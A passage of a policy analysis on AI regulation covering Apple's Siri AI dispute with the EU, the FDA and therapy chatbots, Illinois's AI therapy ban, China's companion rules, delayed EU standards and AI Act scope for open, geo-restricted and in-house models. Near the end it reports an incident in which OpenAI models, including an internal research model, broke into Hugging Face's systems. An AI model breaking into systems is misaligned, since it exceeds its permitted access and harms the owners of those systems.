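Apple already accepts some of this risk on Macs, which run Siri AI. MacRumors reported in November that Gemini for Mac can use apps, files and websites to finish tasks in the background. Macs have always given programs more freedom than iPhones, which keep apps largely separate, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it is hard to argue that Siri AI can never safely run on the same device as powerful rivals.

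Apple doesn't have to open the Mac and Vision Pro to rivals in the same way as the iPhone, so its EU launches on those devices don't show whether it could comply on the iPhone.

### The two accounts of June 2026

Apple said on 8 June that the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data, and control over other apps, as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. It had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which rival assistants would use the same features as Siri AI, to be phased in over the 18 months after launch. Apple said the Commission had rejected this and all its other proposals.

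The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, gave a different account the next day, saying the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products. According to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), he said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a compliant solution. He added that the Commission would not grant one, just as a police officer would not exempt a driver from the speed limit.

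Both sides may have been describing the same proposal. "Exemption" would be a fairly accurate word for it if rival assistants had received almost nothing until the seventeenth month, but an unfair one if they had received most functions in the second. Neither account gives the most important detail, the order in which Apple planned to open the functions.

Regnier was right that Apple may launch what it likes, but he didn't mention that Apple has to give rivals equal access once Siri AI is on European iPhones. If it can't, it is breaking the law. The maximum fine is 10% of annual worldwide turnover, according to Clubic's *Navigateurs sur iPhone*. Apple's revenue was $114.5 billion in the three months to 26 September, and 10% of that quarter alone would be more than $11 billion.

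The Commission has imposed much smaller fines than that. In July it fined Google €890 million for two breaches unrelated to AI assistants (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). Apple could afford a fine of that size, but it had reason to take the risk seriously.

### Did Apple need 18 months?

Apple's own plan implies that it lacked the capacity to comply at launch, but only temporarily. Apple has designed a solution and wants 18 months to introduce it, so it is not claiming that compliance is impossible. If Apple had launched Siri AI in the EU in September 2026, it would have finished opening the iPhone to rivals in about March 2028.

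The Commission's timetable for Google makes this request look fairly reasonable.

| | Google, under the July decision | Apple, under its rejected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Own assistant in the EU | Already available | September 2026 |
| Rivals get most functions | By 1 August 2027 | Gradually, by about March 2028 |
| Latest deadline | 1 August 2028, for several assistants listening at once | About March 2028 |

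Google has a little over a year from the decision to make most of the changes, or about 18 months from when the Commission opened proceedings in January 2026. If Google's engineers need that long, Apple's probably could not have done everything by September.

The timetable also fits poorly with Regnier's objection that assistants other than Siri AI would not have an equal chance with iPhone users during Apple's 18 months. Rival assistants on Android are in a similar position now. The Commission says they have only restricted access to key functions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU orders Google to open Android, share search data in major shakeup*, and users will not see the changes until July 2027.

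The Commission can reply that Gemini was already on the market when the proceedings began, and that Google got a deadline rather than an exemption. The Hacker News points out that the Commission can still open a separate non-compliance case against Google and fine it. Apple seems to have wanted assurance before launch that it would not face such a case.

Apple may have caused part of the gap itself. Gatekeepers' duties began more than two years before Apple introduced Siri AI, so the company could have built access for rivals alongside its own assistant. Without knowing when Apple started work on the Trusted System Agent, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay it could have avoided.

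### What Google gained by launching first

MacRumors contrasts Apple, which tried to reach an agreement before launching, with Google, which launched Gemini on Android and then dealt with the consequences. Google objected to the Commission's draft measures, and the Commission changed them considerably.

The 27 April draft prohibited Google from restricting who could use the functions. It allowed checks on assistants only if neutral third parties ran them, and only in Google's Play Store. The final decision lets Google require certification for the five functions it may restrict, which include operating other apps through the screen and drafting emails or sending texts. The certification can test whether an assistant asks again before doing something irreversible, whether it limits accidental disclosure of data, and whether its developer has protected it against hijacking. The Commission also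 moved most deadlines from January to August 2027.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, a commentary on competition law, suggests the Commission may be becoming more flexible about how gatekeepers can protect their systems. Google won these changes while Europeans kept using Gemini, so Apple probably did not need to withhold Siri AI to get its security concerns heard.

When Apple complained in June about opening the iPhone without essential protections, the published draft for Android had no certification programme. If officials were privately demanding the same from Apple, its complaint had some basis at the time. In July the Commission accepted certification for some of the functions that worried Apple most, but Apple continued to withhold Siri AI.

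Apple could still object to parts of the final decision. Six functions, including continuous access to the microphone, the camera and the contents of the screen, require user consent but no certification. Users can also let an uncertified assistant use the other five. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the decision "threatens device security". This is only modest support for Apple, because Google has the same commercial interest in keeping rivals out.

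The Trusted System Agent might also fail under the Android rules because they bar Google from imposing stricter protections on other companies than on its own services. If Apple gave Siri AI direct access and sent competitors through an intermediary, it would probably break an equivalent rule. Apple might satisfy that rule if Siri AI used the intermediary too, but it did not say in its announcement whether Siri AI would.

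Apple's treatment of web browsers also gives the Commission a reason to distrust access that depends on Apple's conditions. Since iOS 17.4, Apple has let other companies use their own browser engines, the software that turns a site's code into a page, on EU iPhones. But Mozilla says it would have to publish a second Firefox app to do so (Shivam, 2026, *Why Mozilla wants EU to challenge Apple's iPhone browser restrictions*). Existing users would then have to download that app and transfer their bookmarks and passwords by hand.

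Mozilla and its allies asked the Commission in November to open formal proceedings. They say no browser maker has moved its existing users to a new engine, more than two and a half years after the DMA's deadline, as Clubic reports. Apple says its conditions protect users from malicious websites. Mozilla and its allies compete with Apple and are not neutral, but officials who have followed the dispute might reasonably want firm commitments before accepting an 18-month plan.

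### Frustrated users as pressure

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, argued in his newsletter on 4 October that Apple was using the delay partly as leverage. According to iPhone Italia's summary, Apple hopes unhappy users will increase the pressure on EU institutions to revise some of their demands. Other websites repeated the claim with varying confidence. appgefahren's *Siri AI lässt Europa weiter warten* presents it as Gurman's supposition, while the headline of van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026) accuses Apple of blackmailing the EU. Apple has not confirmed the claim, so it is best treated as an experienced reporter's inference.

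Apple probably loses little by withholding Siri AI, which fits Gurman's account and makes the withdrawal only weak evidence that Apple can't meet the rules. The assistant has no price yet, though Actualidad iPhone's *Siri AI* (2026) reports that Apple plans to charge for heavier use. It is also still in beta and doesn't support German, so many Europeans could not have used it in their own language.

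The range of missing features also suggests that security was not Apple's only concern. Apple withheld all of Siri AI from European iPhones, including its writing tools and an app for revisiting old conversations. Those features seem to need much less control over other apps than booking a table or sending a message. Apple might have launched a reduced version without the riskiest functions. It may have had technical reasons not to, since the parts could depend on one another, and even a reduced version might use functions that rivals could demand. But if Apple had been worried only about actions across apps, it would have had good reason to try a reduced version.

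mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that Apple hadn't finished Siri AI and found the EU a convenient villain. The missing languages give this some support. Yet Siri AI launched in English in September and added French, Spanish and Portuguese, among others, in October. An unfinished German version doesn't explain why people in Ireland, France, Spain and Portugal still cannot use it on their iPhones.

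Apple probably could not have given rivals safe and equal access by September, but it could have launched anyway and negotiated afterwards, as Google did. By withholding Siri AI instead, it avoided the risk of a fine and kept more bargaining power. Inability will also become a less convincing explanation over time. If Apple's estimate was honest and it kept working on the Trusted System Agent after June, it should finish by about the end of 2027, so a longer absence would need another explanation.

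### Apple Intelligence in the EU and China

Apple Intelligence, the company's earlier set of AI features, reached other markets in October 2024 and the EU in late March 2025, according to Infobae. Gurman's best case for Siri AI was a similar delay of about five months, which would put an EU launch in early 2027.

After a delay of months, Apple launched Apple Intelligence in Europe without any change to the text of the DMA. The delay doesn't show whether Apple used that time for engineering, negotiation or both. It is also an imperfect guide to Siri AI, because tools for summarising and proofreading messages need far less access to other apps than an assistant that acts in them.

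Chinese users waited much longer. Apple began a trial for developers in China on 4 November 2026, two years after the first release elsewhere, and planned to open the features to the public in December, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports. China requires AI providers to register with its internet regulator, process data domestically and use local data centres. The Google and OpenAI models that Apple uses elsewhere are not available in China. Apple reportedly talked to several Chinese companies, chose Alibaba's Qwen, and obtained approval in July.

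Apple was therefore willing to change its suppliers and give up some control to enter a large market. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, called the partnership "a structural concession" and attributed the delay to compliance costs rather than slow research and development. The first Chinese release has 18 features but not the new Siri, so at that stage iPhone users in both China and the EU were without it. The partnership does not mean that Apple gives way more readily to Beijing than to Brussels.

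The obstacles in China and the EU also differ. Apple needed approval before it could launch in China, but it could solve much of the problem by finding a local supplier. The EU requires no prior approval, but a supplier can't solve the problem there because the law requires Apple itself to open the iPhone to competitors, which threatens an advantage Apple would like to keep.

Apple's results in China also suggest that it may lose little by withholding AI features. Its revenue in Greater China rose 21% in the latest quarter, before it had launched Apple Intelligence on the mainland. Revenue might have risen faster with those features, but customers evidently kept buying iPhones without them. If Europeans do the same, Apple can sustain a long dispute with the Commission.

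### The dispute by December 2026

Apple and the EU kept talking after exchanging accusations in June. According to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026), Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, held a video call with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, on 30 June. John Ternus replaced Cook in September, and around the end of October Apple itself began describing its work with the EU as constructive.

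mobiFlip reported on 2 November that the podcaster Malte Kirchner had heard at an Apple event that the outlook was more optimistic than Apple's official wording suggested. It guessed that Siri AI would arrive in the EU in spring 2027 with iOS 27.5. This is second-hand optimism with a guess added to it, so it is much weaker evidence than an announcement from Apple or the Commission would be.

On 3 November, Apple released a preview of tools that let app developers connect their products to Siri AI. A restaurant app, for example, can use them to let Siri AI book a table. The Commission wants a different kind of access, and the DMA dispute is about whether ChatGPT or Gemini can do what Siri AI does on the phone. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* makes the same distinction and notes that Apple kept the EU restriction in place.

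In early December, Siri AI worked in Spanish on Macs in Spain but was still missing from EU iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches, according to Actualidad iPhone. Apple had also begun testing it on the HomePod mini 2 speaker in eight countries, none of them in the EU. Apple said it was still negotiating with the Commission and gave no launch date.

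## When has an AI rule left firms no workable way to comply?

The disputes over ChatGPT, Llama and Siri AI all leave it unclear whether the firm could have complied. It is easier to show that firms had no workable way to comply when the regulator admits that something they needed was missing. The best examples so far are the US rules on therapy chatbots and the EU's rules on high-risk AI. Illinois and China have also driven AI services off the market, but Illinois intended to do so, and the Chinese case is hard to interpret.

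### Woebot and the FDA

Woebot was a chatbot that led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment for anxiety and depression. Woebot Health launched it in 2017 and announced in April 2025 that it would retire the app on 30 June, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Aguilar (2025) reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*. Aguilar added that the FDA had not explained how developers should test products based on large language models.

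The FDA's requirements were already a burden for Woebot Health before it tried to add generative AI, so the missing guidance on language models can't be the whole reason for the closure.

The FDA had specified a good deal about conventional therapy software. Its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) explains that software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. The maker of a low- to moderate-risk product can get authorisation by showing that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. If there is no similar product, the maker can ask the FDA to classify its product as a new type. High-risk devices face a stricter review.

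The FDA also describes the trials it expects. People in mental health studies often improve on a placebo, so developers typically need a randomised trial in which the control group uses a sham app, which should match the real one in everything except the therapy. Fewer than 20 digital mental health products without AI had obtained authorisation by November 2025. The route was narrow and expensive, but companies could use it. Woebot Health had itself won the FDA's "Breakthrough" designation for a postpartum depression product in 2021.

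The FDA had not settled what the maker of a language model would need to prove. It acknowledged in its summary that makers of newer technologies such as generative AI may not know what evidence to provide. The agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none for mental health.

Four months after Woebot closed, the FDA was still asking its advisers basic questions. It described a hypothetical chatbot that treats major depression and asked them what a trial should measure, how long it should follow patients, and whether benchmarks could replace some clinical evidence. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers doubted that a waiting-list control group would be adequate, but they did not design a standard trial. In *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, Craven (2025) described them as sometimes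 lost for words.

A sham version of a chatbot is hard to design. If it listens sympathetically and asks sensible questions, it may already be giving some therapy, and if it doesn't, patients may guess that they have the fake. Updates are also hard to test. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) points out that a new model may answer differently, which changes what the patient says next, so developers can't simply replay old conversations. The point is sound, though Innolitics sells regulatory advice and has an interest in making the process seem difficult.

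Woebot Health could run a trial. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, by its researchers Campellone, Flom and colleagues, reports one that was randomised but exploratory. However, the company could not know which trial would satisfy the FDA, and a wrong guess would be expensive for a small firm.

The FDA has since confirmed that the gap was real, mainly through its efforts to fill it. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by 19 October. On its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. More than a year after Woebot closed, the question it had faced still had no official answer.

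The FDA also offers a temporary workaround through its TEMPO pilot. It says participating companies can ask it not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One participant, the London company Limbic, now offers a telephone therapist called Unpacked to people with depression on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient, and the service excludes anyone with suicidal thoughts.

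Limbic had unusually good evidence for such a product. In its main study, 227 volunteers each had one session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or a language model with Limbic's safety and reasoning software. Clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the models with Limbic's software above both the models alone and the humans. The study measured the quality of single sessions, not whether patients got better. Even so, it shows that a company could produce relevant evidence before the FDA had said exactly what it wanted.

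A company could also win FDA clearance for a product that uses a language model by limiting what the model does. In December 2025 the agency cleared UpDoc's diabetes app, in which the model talks to patients while a fixed algorithm calculates insulin doses, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. This approach doesn't work as well for therapy because the conversation itself is the treatment.

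Woebot's closure therefore reflected both a gap in regulation and an ordinary commercial decision. A generative version had no settled route to authorisation, and Darcy found the existing app's route too costly. She doesn't seem to have been bargaining, since she closed the product and kept a team of nine working on something the FDA wouldn't regulate.

Other companies were already offering chatbots outside the medical device rules. Slingshot AI, for example, offers its chatbot Ash as a "wellness" product. Its psychologist Thomas Hull told the FDA's advisers that existing rules already dealt with the main risks of such products, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Therapy-like chatbots therefore still reached the public, and the gap mainly hurt developers who wanted to make medical claims and prove them.

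### Illinois banned the service on purpose

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, prohibits anyone from using AI for therapeutic decision-making but lets licensed professionals use it for administrative and supporting work, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) from IDFPR, the state department that enforces the law. Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health* notes that the Act took effect immediately and allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

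Ash soon blocked new users in Illinois. In a message quoted in AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*, Ash said that the state was "currently figuring out how to set policies around services like Ash" and that it had "decided not to operate" there in the meantime. The message made the rules sound undecided, although the law was already in force.

A firm can always comply with a ban by not selling the banned product. When Ash blocked people in Illinois, it was probably doing what legislators wanted, much as a casino does when it closes in a state that outlaws gambling. Because legislators weren't asking Ash to become safer by a deadline, its departure doesn't show whether they misjudged what AI companies can do.

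The ban may still be bad policy. Some people in Illinois may have nobody else to talk to, and others may take their problems to a general chatbot that wasn't designed to help with them. The governor said the law would protect the jobs of the state's therapists, which critics can fairly call protectionism. But these are objections to the legislature's goals, and a regulator can't resolve them by giving firms more time or clearer instructions.

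The ban left some uncertainty about which products it covered. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that the law doesn't prohibit wellness apps such as Calm, a meditation guide. The maker of a chatbot for stress might reasonably wonder whether the ban applies to its product. Ash had made its own position worse by marketing itself as the first AI designed for therapy. It could have changed its advertising, but that would not have been enough if the chatbot still did what a therapist does.

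### China's rules on AI companions

Two of China's largest technology companies reacted to new rules on AI companions almost as if the rules were a ban. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The rules took effect on 15 July, so firms had 96 days to prepare.

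In early July, Alibaba and ByteDance announced that they would disable user-created characters, such as tutors, role-playing partners and companions, in their assistants, Qwen and Doubao. Qwen removed its humanlike characters on 10 July and Doubao followed on 15 July, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. The Next Web's *ByteDance and Alibaba kill custom AI companions as China's new rules bite* (2026) reports that Tencent had withdrawn a similar feature in June.

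ByteDance and Alibaba both cited uncertainty about the rules, according to Yicai's *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that Alibaba was taking the feature down until it could work out how to comply. Neither company is reported to have said which requirement caused the problem, so outsiders have to infer it.

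Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules that set content requirements, require safety assessments and measures against addiction, and give extra protection to children and elderly people. Chinese platforms have long filtered content, but emotional dependence is the most likely obstacle to compliance. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that the rules treat such dependence as a harm in itself, whatever the chatbot says.

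Suppose a widower talks every evening to a character he has modelled on his late wife, and no single message breaks a rule. To decide whether he is dependent, the company would have to judge months of conversation against a threshold, and psychologists would probably disagree about where to set it. A company that designs its own companions can at least make them less clingy, but one that lets users write the characters has to control millions of personalities it didn't design.

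That would be a real capacity gap, but the withdrawals are weak evidence for it. Both companies kept their assistants running and gave up one feature, a small sacrifice to avoid a quarrel with a powerful regulator. They may have decided that the feature wasn't worth the work. ByteDance also planned to make users' old characters and chats unrecoverable after 15 October. A company expecting to relaunch within months would have had some reason to keep them.

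There is no sign that the two companies were bargaining. Users complained loudly, but neither company appears to have publicly asked for a weaker rule or brought the feature back. If no competitor lawfully offered user-made companions after 15 July, the rules may have worked as a ban in practice. Beijing may not mind, since it worries about people becoming attached to machines.

### The EU's missing standards

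The EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI without any well-known product having to leave the market first. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts a year later. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law days before the first deadline, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

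The main reason was the lack of harmonised standards. These are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to turn general legal duties into procedures. For example, the Act requires the data used to train a high-risk system to be "sufficiently representative". It doesn't specify how many applicants over 55 a hiring tool's data should include, or how the company that makes the tool should check, but a standard can set out a method.

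Standards also offer legal protection. Under Article 40 of the Act, once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The company can then show an inspector that it followed the standard, instead of having to defend its own interpretation of "sufficiently".

In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. That would have given companies 15 months to apply them before the duties began in August 2026. But the main standards were still unfinished as that date approached. Many member states had also been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the rules.

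For most companies, this made compliance legally uncertain but not impossible. Standards are voluntary, so the hiring company could have chosen and documented a sensible method, assessed its own tool and launched. But it might have had to redo the work once the standard appeared, and it couldn't be sure an inspector would accept its method.

Makers of biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, had a harder problem. Article 43 of the 2024 Act let them assess their own systems only if they applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Because the standards were missing, they lost that option and needed an outside body to do the assessment, while member states were still setting up the system for approving such bodies.

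Civil liberties groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the postponement as a concession to industry. Their criticism has some basis, since dozens of large European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. Companies also supply many of the experts who write the standards, so industry can benefit from a delay its own people helped cause.

Critics can also point out that the EU had other options. Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications itself when standards are late. The postponement also covers duties that need no technical standard. For example, an employer that uses a high-risk system at work must tell the affected staff, which it can do by email. By delaying all of these duties together, the EU left people without protections that firms could have provided on time.

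These are good arguments that the delay was too broad, but they don't show that the gap was invented. The standards were verifiably late before the companies published their request. The companies had also asked for a pause on the duties for general-purpose models and didn't get it. Those duties had a code of practice that explained how to comply, while the high-risk duties had nothing equivalent. Of the two, the EU delayed only the duties without such guidance, which is what one would expect if the late standards influenced its decision as well as the lobbying.

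The Commission first proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan around, but companies will face the same problem in December 2027 if the standards are late again.

### Who was missing what

In the American and European cases, firms were waiting for something they couldn't produce themselves. Woebot Health could hire engineers and run trials, but it couldn't decide what the FDA would accept. A maker of face recognition software couldn't publish its own harmonised standard. Anyone can check whether guidance or a standard exists, so a regulator doesn't have to trust the firm's account. Apple, by contrast, was waiting for its own engineering work, and only Apple knew how long that would take.

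Neither rule demanded something known to be technically impossible. The Chinese duty on dependence comes closest, if companies have read it correctly. The EU's main mistake was to set a compliance date without making sure that companies would have the means to comply by then. The FDA, which had no new deadline to move, applied an old authorisation system to a new kind of product before working out what evidence the product needed.

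Small firms seem to have suffered more, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. At the FDA's November meeting, the head of the small software company CooperSoft asked for clearer evidence requirements and lower fees, and the head of Kintsugi, which screens voices for signs of depression, complained of long regulatory cycles. Both companies would gain from easier rules, but a long wait does hurt a company more when it has only one product to sell. Woebot Health gave up its core product, while Alibaba and ByteDance each lost one feature of a much larger service.

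Exceptions don't necessarily correct the imbalance. According to MedTech Dive, TEMPO had only four participants after Limbic and another company joined. One of the four is Dexcom, a large maker of glucose monitors. Limbic brought seven peer-reviewed papers and data from thousands of users. A start-up without such a record faces much the same uncertainty as Woebot did.

In Europe, a large company can pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty and send staff to the committees that write the standards. A small company depends more on the finished standards. The extra time helps it, but if it had already paid to be ready for August 2026, it spent that money 16 months before competitors that waited.

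## Do open weights, territorial licences or in-house use take a model outside the rules?

A developer that can't meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, or doesn't want to, has options besides staying out of Europe. It can publish the model's weights under an open licence, publish them under a licence that excludes the EU, or keep the model for its own staff. Publishing open weights removes some of the duties for smaller models but none for the largest. A clear territorial exclusion probably takes the developer outside this part of the Act, but whoever then brings the model to Europe takes on the duties. Lawyers still disagree about whether the Act covers models that never leave the company.

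### What the open-source exemption removes

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's current text, gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give documentation to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 also requires companies based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before they offer the model there.

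The European Commission says that an open-source release removes the documentation duties and the duty to appoint a representative, but the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that anyone can inspect an open model, so separate documentation of how it works matters less. But published weights don't necessarily show what the developer trained the model on, or whether it respected the wishes of authors who had reserved their rights.

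Many models that people call "open" don't qualify. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. According to the guidelines, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with more than a set number of users to ask for separate permission. The developer may require credit, and may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups.

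The developer also can't charge for the model indirectly, though it may sell optional support. It loses the exemption if it hosts the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there, or if it collects users' personal data in exchange for access, unless it needs the data purely for security. It must also publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture, capabilities, limitations and use. The documentation would have included some of this information anyway, so the exemption saves less work than it seems to.

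### Why the largest models get no exemption

Suppose a Canadian company trains two language models on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) each and publishes both under the same open licence. One has 10 billion parameters and the other 300 billion. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this estimate, the smaller model took about 6 × 10²³ operations and the larger about 1.8 × 10²⁵.

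Both are above 10²³, the level at which the Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose. Only the larger is above 10²⁵, where the law presumes systemic risk.

| Duty | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
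| Summary of training data | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The case for the exemption is that openness gives people information about a model. That is a reason to waive paperwork, but openness doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous. If the larger model could help someone attack a power grid, publishing its weights would also give that ability to people the developer would have refused as customers.

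The company could argue that its larger model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission would require it to prove that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards wouldn't help its argument, because in the Commission's view a risk that needs safeguards is still a systemic risk. The duties apply while the Commission decides. The company might have a decent case if its model is only slightly above the threshold, because the Commission compares it with the most advanced models, which keep improving.

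The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold is as capable as those above it or has an equivalent impact. That model would then lose its exemption, even though its licence had not changed.

Legislators added these tiers while negotiating the Act. Uuk (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI rather than the models behind them, and that the lighter treatment of open models came from the December 2023 deal.

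### Licences that exclude a territory

Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, released the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 in September 2025. Its licence (Tencent, 2025) begins with a warning in capital letters that it doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Tencent put the files on public sites such as Hugging Face, so a designer in Madrid can download them about as easily as one in Mumbai, but only the one in Mumbai has permission to use them.

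Tencent's exclusion is broader than the one in Meta's Llama licences, which let Europeans use finished products that contain the model. Tencent also forbids using or displaying the model's output in the excluded places. A Brazilian advertising agency could make a poster with Hunyuan and hang it in São Paulo, but not in Lisbon.

Tencent doesn't explain the exclusion in the licence. The AI Act can't be the reason for excluding the UK and South Korea, because it isn't law in either country. Strict data protection laws in the EU, the UK and South Korea might explain the exclusion, but Brazil has one too and Tencent didn't exclude it. Like Llama, the model is royalty-free, so the exclusion costs Tencent little and is poor evidence that the company couldn't comply with those laws.

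A company that brings such a model to the EU anyway can become its provider. Suppose a company in Singapore builds a poster-design app on a general-purpose image model and starts selling it in Spain. Normally the model's original developer counts as the provider, even if it supplied the model only in Singapore. But under the Commission's guidelines, the app company becomes the provider if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, interprets the guidelines the same way.

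The app company would have to document a training process it never saw and summarise data it doesn't have. It can't use the open-source exemption, because a licence that excludes Europeans isn't open source under the Act. If it built the app on Hunyuan, it would also be breaking Tencent's licence. The company can't meet these duties, but it took them on by choosing that model and can avoid them by choosing another.

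Because of the same point about licences, a developer cannot combine the first two routes. The open-source exemption requires letting Europeans use the model, so a developer that excludes them has to rely entirely on the exclusion.

A licence excluding the EU may not be enough on its own if the files are easy to download in Europe. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as placed on the EU market when a developer first uploads it to a public repository "for direct download on the Union market". A strict regulator could argue that an upload without a geographic block meets that description, whatever the licence terms. The developer could answer that the Act regulates supply, and that it has refused to supply the model for use in the EU. The developer has the better argument, since the Commission accepts clear exclusions elsewhere in the guidelines. However, the guidelines aren't binding,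 and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The law firm Weil, in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, advises American providers that want to stay outside the AI Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. A developer can do this by adding a paragraph, and it doesn't have to prove that it tried to comply first. The exclusion helps only with the AI Act. The guidelines don't cover other EU laws, so a developer worried about data protection or liability needs to address those separately.

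### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies often use a model themselves long before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). A company could in principle keep a model in-house permanently and use it to write software, check contracts or design better models.

Weil says the Act generally doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, as long as the model isn't essential for providing a product or service to others and doesn't affect people's rights. Under the Commission's guidelines, an internal model that fails either condition counts as placed on the market.

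A model that only writes up minutes of staff meetings is clearly outside the rules. A model that ranks job applicants in Dublin affects their rights, so it is probably covered even though no customer uses it. A private model that helps engineers build the company's next commercial model is harder to classify. If the engineers could have done the same work more slowly without it, it isn't obvious that the model was "essential" to the product.

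Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers many models used in-house. He reasons that an internal model needs tools to be really useful, such as access to the company's code and computers, and that a model with tools is part of what the Act calls an AI system. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service for its own use in the EU. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The duties on general-purpose models would then apply to it.

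The obvious objection to Pistillo's reading is that the Act's article on scope mentions placing a general-purpose model on the market but not putting one into service. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override one, and the recital Pistillo relies on also excludes purely internal processes. A company that ran its model only in California could argue that it wasn't using the model in the EU, though Pistillo points out that the Act also covers systems whose output people use there.

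Companies could also rely on the Act's exception for AI that they develop and use only for scientific research. Pistillo thinks the exception is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at a product differently. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale laboratory work from work to develop or improve a product. On that reading, using a model to improve the company's next product isn't purely scientific research. But a comparison with the GDPR could support a broader exception, since its recitals describe scientific research as including privately funded work and technological development.

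Pistillo's reading is plausible but far from settled. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a summarised list of the organisation's work, describes internal models as "not obviously within the scope" of the Act. California's SB 53 avoids this dispute by expressly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

Whether the rules cover in-house models became a more urgent question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI's technical report found that a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. She warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the incident was reportable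 under the Act but that future ones may not be. The incident shows why legislators might want to cover internal models, but it is not evidence that the Act's current text covers them.

A developer that keeps a model in-house to avoid a European rule gives up customers everywhere, not only in Europe. For the largest models, doing this temporarily is also of little use. If the developer later releases the model in the EU, its duty to assess systemic risks covers the model's whole life, which the Commission counts from the start of the main training run.

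### Has a rule driven any developer to open its weights?

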